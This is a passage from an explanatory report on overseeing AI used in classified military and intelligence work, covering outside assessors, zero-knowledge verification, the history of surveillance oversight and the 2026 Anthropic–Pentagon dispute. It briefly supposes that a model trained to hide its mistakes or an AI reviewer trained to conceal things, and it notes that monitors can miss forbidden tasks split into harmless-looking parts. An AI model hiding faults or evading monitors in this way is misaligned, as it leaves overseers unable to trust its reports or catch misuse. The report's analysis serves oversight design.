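The new assessors can study how a model behaves before it goes onto a classified network, but their agreements do not let them monitor what it does there. Anthropic cannot monitor it either, so it cannot give METR that access. OpenAI has its own researchers with security clearances, but its outside assessors are starting with models in training and models used inside the company.

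Their work could still help users of classified systems. If METR finds that a training run taught a model to hide its mistakes, a military version built from the same weights may have the same fault. METR could not find a problem that an agency adds later, like the ranking model's template fault.

To find that kind of fault, a reviewer would need an invitation from the agency, a clearance and a need to know. The nuclear safety board is a model for making such access permanent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes further, proposing that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block major decisions in an AI project run by the US government, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. Staff could also raise objections anonymously through a representative, using a channel that had to resolve them.

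A board with binding power could stop a dangerous deployment without waiting for pressure from a senator or the press. But a military commander might reasonably object to asking permission for every update during a war. An agency could require approval only for certain changes, such as connecting a model to weapons, and let routine repairs go ahead without it.

### Testing a warhead without learning its design

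Each additional inspector is another person who might leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A group that inspected classified AI would attract far more capable attackers.

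The Skipjack panel shows that careful selection can work, since the cipher stayed secret for the five years until its release. The problem is harder in arms control because the inspectors come from a rival country. They may need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but the owner cannot let them learn how it works.

One early idea was to put a computer between the inspectors and the warhead measurements. It would analyze the measurements in secret and show only a green or red light. But the inspectors might suspect that the owner had rigged the light, and the owner might suspect that the inspectors had hidden a recorder in the machine.

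Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues had invented such proofs for mathematics in the 1980s. Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to a physical object:

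1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to believe is real, for example by picking one at random from missiles on duty.
2. The owner prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors out of the inspectors' sight. Each detector starts with a secret count already in it.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
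4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects. Dense or thick parts stop more of them, so the neutrons that get through would normally form an image of the design. Each detector adds its share to the count already in it.
5. The inspectors read only the totals.

The owner chooses the starting counts so that a real warhead brings every detector to the same total, say 5,000. A detector that should receive 1,200 neutrons starts at 3,800, and the one beside it, which should receive 4,500, starts at 500. Both end near 5,000, so the final counts don't form an image of the warhead.

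The totals vary around 5,000 because neutrons arrive at random. The typical variation in such counts is the square root of the expected number, which is about 71 for 5,000. The starting counts must vary in the same way. If the first detector started at exactly 3,800 every time, only the other 1,200 would vary, by about 35, and inspectors who repeated the test could work back from that smaller variation to the secret 1,200. When both parts vary this way, the total varies by about 71 however it is split between them, so the inspectors learn only what they already expected.

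If the owner submits a fake that lets 1,700 neutrons through to the first detector, the detector's total comes to about 5,500. That exceeds the target by seven times the normal variation, which would almost never happen by chance. A better fake might add only 50 neutrons, too few to notice in one detector. But if 100 detectors were all about 50 too high, the inspectors could average their totals. The average normally varies by only about 7, so the excess would again be about seven times the normal variation.

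The owner could try to cheat by adjusting one set of detectors to suit the fake. But the inspectors have an even chance of putting that set behind the reference warhead, which would make the totals wrong. If they ran the test ten times with fresh detectors, the owner would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten.

The detectors also avoid the problem of the rigged computer because they need no electronics. They are tubes of gel in which a neutron can turn a tiny droplet into a visible bubble, and they never record the secret image on its own. Goldston, Glaser and colleagues showed in 2016 that the method could tell apart different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Real warheads would be harder to check because neutrons of this energy pass through different isotopes of uranium in much the same way, so inspectors would need a further measurement to detect some substitutions.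 The test also shows only that two objects match, so a fake would pass if the reference was the same kind of fake.

### What an AI version would need

Comparing two AI models is easier than comparing two warheads. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the string. A cleared reviewer could examine a model thoroughly and record the hashes of its weights, its standing instructions and its list of tools. A later inspector could ask for the hashes of the copy in use. If they matched, the agency would be running the version that passed the review, and the inspector would have learned nothing about its contents. The same check would also help identify copies that never received a repair.

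The inspector would need to trust the equipment that calculated the hash. Otherwise an agency could keep an approved copy for inspections and run a different one. The harder problem is that a matching model can still be unsafe. Warhead inspectors are looking for an object that matches a real warhead, but a copy of a faulty AI model matches the original and has the same faults.

To test behaviour without revealing secrets, an inspector would need several things at once:

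- a hash that commits the agency to one model before it learns which test cases the inspector will choose
- a pass mark that both sides have agreed in advance
- test cases that resemble the secret work and have reliable answers
- proof that the committed model, and no other, produced the score
- a limit on the number of tests, because each result reveals a little about the system

One requirement is that the ranking model place no more than 1 in 100 important reports outside the daily top 200. To test this, the inspector chooses 500 important reports at random from a sealed archive, and a program shows only whether the model missed more than 12, so the inspector never reads a report. A model exactly at the limit would miss about five, give or take two. The faulty model would miss about 50 and almost certainly fail, because a tenth of the important reports come from the office with the old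 template.

This depends on knowing which reports are important. Analysts have read few of the important reports that the model ranked too low, so an archive of reports they already recognise as important would omit most of these. A fair sample would have to come from all incoming reports, of which about 1 in 50 is important. To find 500 important reports, the agency's analysts would have to read about 25,000, which would take 125 days if they did nothing else. The agency could start with a smaller sample, but might miss a less common fault.

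Proving that the right model produced the score is mainly a technical problem. Cryptographers can build zero-knowledge proofs that a particular model gave a particular answer, but producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Secure chips could prove it with less computing by running the test in a sealed part of the processor and signing the result. Both sides would have to trust the chip and its software, as they would have had to trust the computer with the green and red lights.

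Scher suggests another way to check a ban on AI research: an AI system reads all of an organisation's code and experiment records but reports only possible violations. A similar reviewer could read a classified model's transcripts and report only the kinds of failure that both sides had agreed to disclose. Unlike a pass mark, it could reveal problems that nobody had written a test for. Inspectors would have to make sure that the reviewer ran every time, that it was competent, and that nobody could trick it or had trained it to hide things. The agency would also have to check that the reports could not leak secrets, so it might let the reviewer choose only from a fixed list of warnings. A fault that fit none of the warnings would then go unreported until a cleared person read the full record.

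## Oversight by legislatures, courts and watchdogs

Members of two congressional committees, the judges of one court and the staff of several watchdog offices have a legal right to see some secret files. The test for each body is whether it learned of a problem inside a secret programme and whether the programme then changed. Most of the evidence comes from surveillance, because governments have declassified much more about it than about military AI.

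### The Church Committee and its successors

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh of The New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. The next month the Senate created a temporary committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, to investigate. The committee had subpoena power and about 150 staff, and it spent more than a year on the records of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. It found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, that the FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups, and that the NSA had been getting copies of most telegrams leaving the United States since 1945.

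The defence secretary ended the telegram programme in May 1975, while Congress was still investigating. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which made agencies go to a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. *The Double Black Box*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), treats this period as an example of Congress at its most effective. But a newspaper story prompted the investigation, and by then the telegram programme had run for 30 years.

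The Senate and the House later set up permanent intelligence committees. The law requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed", and they can issue subpoenas and influence agencies' budgets. Their staff have clearances, but few are engineers. The committees learn about most programmes from the agencies that run them, and this arrangement has failed in two ways.

Legislative oversight can fail when an agency does not tell legislators enough. The CIA began its brutal interrogations of terrorism suspects in 2002 but did not brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until September 2006, although a few leaders knew earlier. The committee opened a full study in 2009, after the press had revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff read more than six million pages and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress about how harsh its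 methods were and what they had achieved. By then President Obama had ended the programme.

Oversight can also fail when legislators learn of a problem but cannot get anyone to act on it. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, and thought the public would object. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden could not correct him in public without revealing classified information. The programme became public three months later only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it.

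### Telephone records and the surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. Its eleven federal judges, chosen by the chief justice, work in secret and usually hear only the government's side. They can refuse a request, attach conditions or hold officials in contempt. They have legal staff and, since 2015, have been able to appoint outside advisers, including technical ones, but they have no engineers to inspect an agency's systems.

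In May 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect the telephone records that Wyden later asked about. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts were allowed to search them only with numbers they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" were linked to particular terrorist groups. According to its *Report of the US* (2009), the U.S. government notified the court on 15 January 2009 that the NSA had also been searching with other numbers. Justice Department lawyers had noticed the problem at an NSA briefing a few days earlier.

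The cause was an automated "alert list" of telephone numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. Every day, a program compared new call records with the list and flagged any matches. The NSA had told the court in 2006 that it had vetted all 3,980 numbers on the list, and it repeated much the same description until December 2008. In March 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) found that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers then on the list, about one in nine, met the required standard.

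The false description lasted because nobody who knew better checked it properly. The NSA lawyer who drafted it had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". But lawyers and technical staff used the same terms to mean different things, and the agency admitted that no single person fully understood how the system worked. Some staff thought the court's rule covered only "archived" data and that the NSA could search records freely until it archived them. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity".

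The NSA's repairs also failed. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The agency retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst did not install the change. That winter two others searched with 280 more unchecked numbers, apparently despite the new software and training. In February 2009 a wider review found a second automated tool that had been breaking the rule since 2006.

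The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) had first demanded to know who in the government had known about the problem, and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings. On 2 March Walton let the NSA keep collecting records but barred analysts from searching them unless the court approved each case or there was an imminent threat to life. Before regular searches could resume, the government had to swear that it had tested its technical fixes and that they worked. Walton also asked for better evidence of the programme's value, because the government had cited only three new preliminary FBI investigations resulting from nearly three years of searches.

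By the autumn, analysts could search again, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which collects court records, notes that Walton was still dealing with serious violations. The court had changed how the NSA ran the programme, but only after the government reported its own failure. Walton wrote that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program".

An engineer with access to the alert list and the list of approved numbers could have found the fault in minutes by comparing them. The judges had only a written description that nobody had checked. An overseer who read the invented intelligence agency's account of its ranking model would have the same problem. The account would not mention the template fault, because nobody at the agency knows about it.

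### The privacy board's two verdicts

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Its members can read classified files and interview officials but can only recommend changes. PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* summarises the board's legal duties as concerning action against terrorism. Most military AI therefore falls outside them.

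In 2014 all five members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board were lawyers. After Snowden's leaks, the board examined two surveillance programmes and reached very different conclusions about them. In January 2014 it reported on the telephone records programme. Three of the five members concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis and should end. The board also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the United States.

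In July the board reported on Section 702 of the surveillance act, under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. This can also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with them. The board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but it had doubts about some features and recommended ten changes.

The contrast between the two reports makes both more credible. Opponents of mass surveillance could not say that the board approved every secret programme, and officials could not say that it opposed them all. The members had also read the case files behind the government's claims of success, which outsiders could not see.

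Both programmes changed. Obama announced tighter limits on searches of the telephone records in January 2014, after meeting the board, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection the following year. A second expert panel, an appeals court ruling and public anger also contributed. The agencies adopted, at least in part, most of the board's recommendations on Section 702. But the board did not discover either programme, and it reviewed the telephone records programme more than seven years after the surveillance court first approved it.

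### Britain's inspectors at MI5

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has more power than the American board. For the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, a minister signs the warrant and then the commissioner or another judge must approve it. The commissioner also has inspectors who visit the agencies, and a Technology Advisory Panel of outside scientists and engineers.

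In February 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it might be breaking the rules on storing intercepted data. One of its computer systems held copies of material that staff could not reliably track or delete. Fulford sent in inspectors the next month. He concluded that MI5's handling of the data had been "undoubtedly unlawful" and made clear that future warrants would depend on its progress in fixing the problem. MI5 needed warrants to do its work, so it had a strong reason to cooperate.

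In 2023 a tribunal found serious failings at MI5 going back to late 2014. Some people there had known of the risks for years. The commissioner's inspectors had visited MI5 during that time, but even with regular access and technical advice they did not find the failings, which MI5 had not mentioned. The commissioner's powers cover surveillance but not military targeting, so this office could not inspect the AI in Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web.

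| Problem | Began | Overseer learned | How the overseer learned | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA copies of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | An investigation prompted by the press | 30 years |
| CIA interrogations | 2002 | 2006 (full Senate committee) | A CIA briefing | About 4 years |
| NSA alert list | May 2006 | January 2009 | A government notice | 2 years 8 months |
| MI5 data storage | 2014 or earlier | February 2019 | A report from MI5 | At least 4 years |

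Fulford and Walton each got changes within months of learning about a problem, because each could withhold something the agency needed. They took much longer to learn about the problems, and with similar delays an agency might replace a faulty AI model before its overseer heard of the fault.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former government lawyer, argues that AI makes this kind of oversight even harder. She made the case in a short Just Security article, *The Double Black Box*, and then in a 2025 book of the same name. The outer box is the secrecy of national security work. The inner box is the AI models that agencies are introducing into that work. Even the developers of these models often cannot explain how a model reached a particular answer.

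Deeks judges government by whether it acts lawfully and competently, gives reasons for its decisions and can be held responsible for them. Secrecy already makes all of these hard to check. With AI, even an official who is forced to answer questions may not know the answers. When a strike goes wrong, for example, the commander might blame the model, the company might blame the agency's data, and neither might be able to explain the mistake.

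*Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, explains how this affects particular overseers. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train a model. Members of Congress may not know whether an important intelligence report came from an AI tool, or how much independence a weapon had when it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

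Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who interviewed Deeks for the podcast, replied that people are black boxes too. They often give false reasons for what they did, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks answered that Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the inconsistencies show, which may be harder with a machine. But a tester can give a model the same report a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with an official. The template test would expose the ranking model's fault without any explanation of how the model works.

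Rozenshtein also argued that AI might follow the law better than people do, because an agency can train a model on examples of lawful targeting much more directly than it can train a tired or frightened soldier. He said that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers and that excessive caution about them would lead to deaths. Deeks agreed that AI weapons could follow the law better than people do, but described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues that suggests this would be difficult to achieve.

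Shay's team asked 52 programmers to write software that would detect speeding in real driving data. One group had to apply the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third received detailed instructions. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers. The programmers had to decide such things as whether three seconds of speeding counted, and whether two offences a few miles apart were one violation or two. The laws of war are much vaguer than a speed limit. A model might apply them consistently but use an interpretation that Congress would reject, and on a classified network few people could find out which interpretation it had learned.

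The third objection is that oversight can reduce the secrecy around a model without making the model itself easier to understand. Congress can make officials testify about a model, but that does not help if they cannot explain it. Deeks accepted most of this. She thought that regular questions would still encourage agencies to buy systems that can partly explain their decisions, and that Congress could withhold funding until a system reached a required level of accuracy. These explanations need testing, because a model can produce a plausible but false one. An accuracy requirement is more useful, provided that someone independent measures the accuracy.

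Deeks is right that the two problems compound each other, but the alert list suggests that secrecy does more harm. The program only matched telephone numbers, yet the NSA did not fully understand it and the court did not know what it did. An overseer able to test the program would not have needed an explanation of it.

### Reporting a system that never stops

Deeks mainly proposes a law for high-risk AI modeled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve each secret operation and tell Congress about it. Under her proposal, the president would approve certain uses of AI after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers. She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff.

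Patel supports more reporting but points out that such laws assume separate events, like a covert operation whose start a president can approve. An AI system that helps run a battlefield may work around the clock and produce thousands of outputs a day, more than Congress could usefully read. Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to judge the information if they received it.

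Agencies could tell Congress when a system exceeds an agreed limit, such as a maximum share of important reports that the ranking model may place too low. Members would not need to understand the model, but an independent team would have to measure its performance.

Courts could also do some of this oversight. The surveillance court reviews the rules for Section 702 every year. Patel suggests that it could examine the programme's use of AI during that review, and that Congress could require agencies to tell the court about a model's training data and error rates. Congress has already required the government to consider declassifying the court's most important opinions. Patel takes the results as evidence that agencies can release more about secret systems than they usually admit.

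### Weaker watchdogs in 2026

The privacy board has not had a quorum since January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members and left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had expertise in technology and cybersecurity, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Felten is a computer scientist, so he was the member best equipped to examine AI.

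LeBlanc and Felten sued and won in May 2025 before Judge Walton, who had also dealt with the alert list. An appeals court suspended their reinstatement that July. It thought the government would probably win because the law that created the board does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). James (2026) was still urging the courts to protect the board in November (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*), but the ruling makes such protection much less likely.

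Before Trump, Obama also left the board unable to act. It had no working membership for years under Obama, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote at the time that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". Members rushed to finish several classified reports before the board lost its quorum again in 2017, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

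The staff still produce reports. In one from April 2026, they praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be searching the data collected under it for Americans' information too rarely. The FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who called the report the work of one member rather than an independent board. The staff may be right, since a fall in searches could mean better compliance or missed threats. But in 2014 five members from both parties had to defend their conclusions to one another, and readers could see where they disagreed.

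Inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within, have also lost protection. They can demand their agency's records, take complaints from staff and report serious problems to Congress. In 2003 CIA employees told their inspector general, John Helgerson, about unauthorised interrogation methods. The agency suspended its harshest methods in 2004, after he investigated and reported, though it later resumed some. Helgerson heard about the abuse more than three years before the full Senate committee did, because people inside the programme could go to him.

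In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Pentagon, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September a judge ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Pentagon's office kept working under an acting head, and in December 2025 it published a critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. By then Hegseth had announced an overhaul of the office's complaints system, saying there would be no more anonymous complaints. An analyst who suspected that an AI system was hiding important reports would have less reason to speak up if commanders could find out who had complained.

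The cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office affect AI most directly. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons by the kind of troops who would use them, and to report the results to Congress and the defence secretary. Two years later, the secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun because it had done poorly in such tests, after the army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. In 2024 the office issued guidance on how to test AI-enabled systems.

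In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that much of its work duplicated that of other offices and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Operational testing continued because the armed services also test their own equipment, but the cut left fewer people who can challenge a favourable result and take the dispute to Congress, just as the Pentagon began to adopt AI faster.

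NSPM-11 relies on the executive to check itself. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the agencies' own testing will include a dedicated test range. However, Horowitz argues that the approach can work only if the people in charge respect institutional checks. The memo also rescinded the 2024 rules, which were the basis for a proposal by Patel to publish summaries of agencies' inventories of high-impact AI.

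### Would new laws reach classified AI?

The main AI bills before Congress mostly regulate the companies that develop frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Before deploying an advanced model, developers would have to submit it to an Energy Department testing programme, which could include classified tests. The requirement would probably cover models sold to the Pentagon.

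Such a law would still miss faults that an agency introduces after delivery, like the one in the ranking model. To cover classified use properly, a law would have to place duties on the agency as well as the developer, and give someone outside the programme the right to test the system as the agency runs it.

Congress already requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The reports cover only a small part of military AI and leave out software that ranks intelligence or suggests targets for people to approve. Nguyen wants Congress to use the annual defence and intelligence bills to write NSPM-11's testing and accountability rules into law and to fund independent evaluation. According to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks expects only small steps unless there is a major crisis.

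Congress could also set an expiry date on agencies' permission to use high-risk AI, so that they would have to come back with evidence that it works. Section 702 has such a date, and its renewal in 2024 gave Congress a chance to add new rules for the FBI. But *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that when Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, collection continued under a one-year certification that the surveillance court had approved in March. An expiry date for AI would put more pressure on an agency if it had to switch the system off that day.

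## AI suppliers and their staff as a check on secret use

The overseers of secret surveillance often learned of problems years late, from the agency itself or from the press. A company that supplies a secret programme might learn of them sooner. *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) describes people and bodies that see government secrets on behalf of a public that cannot. Scholars usually count congressional committees, judges, and leakers or whistleblowers as such surrogates. Deeks adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies.

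Companies often understand the technology better than judges or legislators do, and they can challenge officials in private without leaking anything. But Deeks acknowledges that companies can check the government only while it needs their help.

Deeks wrote about cyber attacks, election interference and terrorism, where a company often has its own evidence, such as traces of an intruder in its network, to compare with what officials tell it. The supplier of a classified AI model usually has less evidence of its own, because the agency holds the prompts, the answers and the record of failures. The supplier can try to make up for this through contract terms, technical control of the model, staff with clearances, the threat of withdrawal, or disclosure.

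### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began to use Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for them, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but its contracts still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

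Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Tests could help to settle the claim about weapons, which is technical, but the claim about surveillance is partly a judgement about gaps in the law, on which an AI company has no special authority.

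The bans were a weak check even before anyone disputed them, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and would have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

Other AI suppliers now have a reason not to ask how the military uses their models, because asking proved risky for Anthropic. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software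 stop working.

### From ultimatum to designation

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform. The Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

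Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions to its usage limits. Michael later testified that the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to request one. He described this as an approval role in military operations. A commander could reasonably object to making such a call during a battle. District Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond those limits.

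Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude its products from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

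Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported that wider ban. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

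### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.) The laws define a supply chain risk similarly, but the differences in wording mattered.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
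|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: suspended the government's actions | 8 April 2026: left the exclusion in force |
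| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the government, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the company had been entitled to a hearing first, and that an open disagreement over contract terms was not sabotage. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future versions. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

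The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic could not switch off a model already in use, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

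Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had meant the law to stop deception by hostile actors, and that it did not cover a contractor openly enforcing limits on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also cover ordinary alignment work, because training a model to refuse some requests means arranging a product's behaviour so that it denies certain uses. Read literally, the definition could apply to almost any safety-trained model, and the secretary could then choose which suppliers to exclude. But the case against Anthropic also depended on its refusal to allow all lawful uses, so a company that accepted those terms would be at less risk of exclusion. The ruling still gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet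 about any limits they think wise.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the exclusion remained in force.

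By then the Pentagon had largely replaced Claude. Michael told reporters in September that the remaining classified work would move to other models by the end of the month, according to Vincent. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in making the switch look successful. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Anthropic had leverage while the Pentagon had no ready alternative. It lost most of that leverage once other companies accepted the terms it had refused, as Deeks's argument would predict.

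### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, and on 2 March added stronger wording on surveillance. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but argued that its technical safeguards made its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It has published only excerpts from the contract.

| Clause or commitment | What OpenAI might detect | What it might miss |
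|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Requests to the servers where its software runs | What users do with the answers |
| Its own safety software, which it can update | Requests that resemble a forbidden use | A forbidden task split into harmless-looking parts |
| Engineers and alignment researchers with clearances | Faults in the work they support | Faults in projects they have no need to know about |
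| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | An attempt to connect the model to a weapon | Targeting work that ends with a person's approval |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | Many similar requests about Americans | Surveillance whose purpose or targets are unclear from the requests |
| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without a new agreement | An agency's request for access | Answers that another office passes on to the agency |

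The cloud-only rule stops the military from running the model on a drone's own computer, so OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this contract. Boaz Barak, who helped design the zero-knowledge warhead test and now also works at OpenAI, gave a personal view in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. Barak doubts that anyone would have used a large cloud model to power such weapons, since autonomous drones need to work when an enemy jams their communications. The rule therefore mainly prevents something unlikely. Barak thinks the military may eventually use OpenAI's models to help people select targets, and wants very extensive tests before that happens.

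The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is narrower than Anthropic's ban. It applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the current directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says later policy changes cannot loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's January 2023 date in a sentence about testing but gives no date in the sentence about human control. If the Pentagon relaxed the rules in its overdue update, its lawyers could argue that the new version applied.

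The surveillance clause covers personal data that the government buys from companies, which was one of the gaps in the law that worried critics. However, it forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst asks the model which phones visited three addresses in one week, the legality may depend on where the addresses are, who owns the phones and what the analyst is investigating. The request that a classifier checks may include none of this information. Barak gives a similar example of an AI tax auditor that could not detect that officials had chosen its targets for political reasons.

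Barak replies that mass surveillance takes a huge number of requests, so a monitor can detect it without catching every request. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each improper request, the chance of it missing all of 1,000 such requests would be about 1 in 23,000. This is a good argument for using a monitor to detect mass surveillance, as long as the monitor does not misread the whole category of request. The argument does not apply to a single bad target recommendation, which the same monitor would miss 99 times out of 100.

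If OpenAI detected a breach, its staff with clearances could raise it with the Pentagon. The published contract excerpts give the company no right to tell Congress, an independent inspector or the public. The only remedy OpenAI names is to terminate the contract, and it might then be unable to explain why. According to Barak, the company's leaders have promised to announce any future work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. He also wants the company to publish how it tests for misuse, even if the results must stay secret. From such disclosures, the public would learn that the company had taken on riskier work, but not whether anything had gone wrong.

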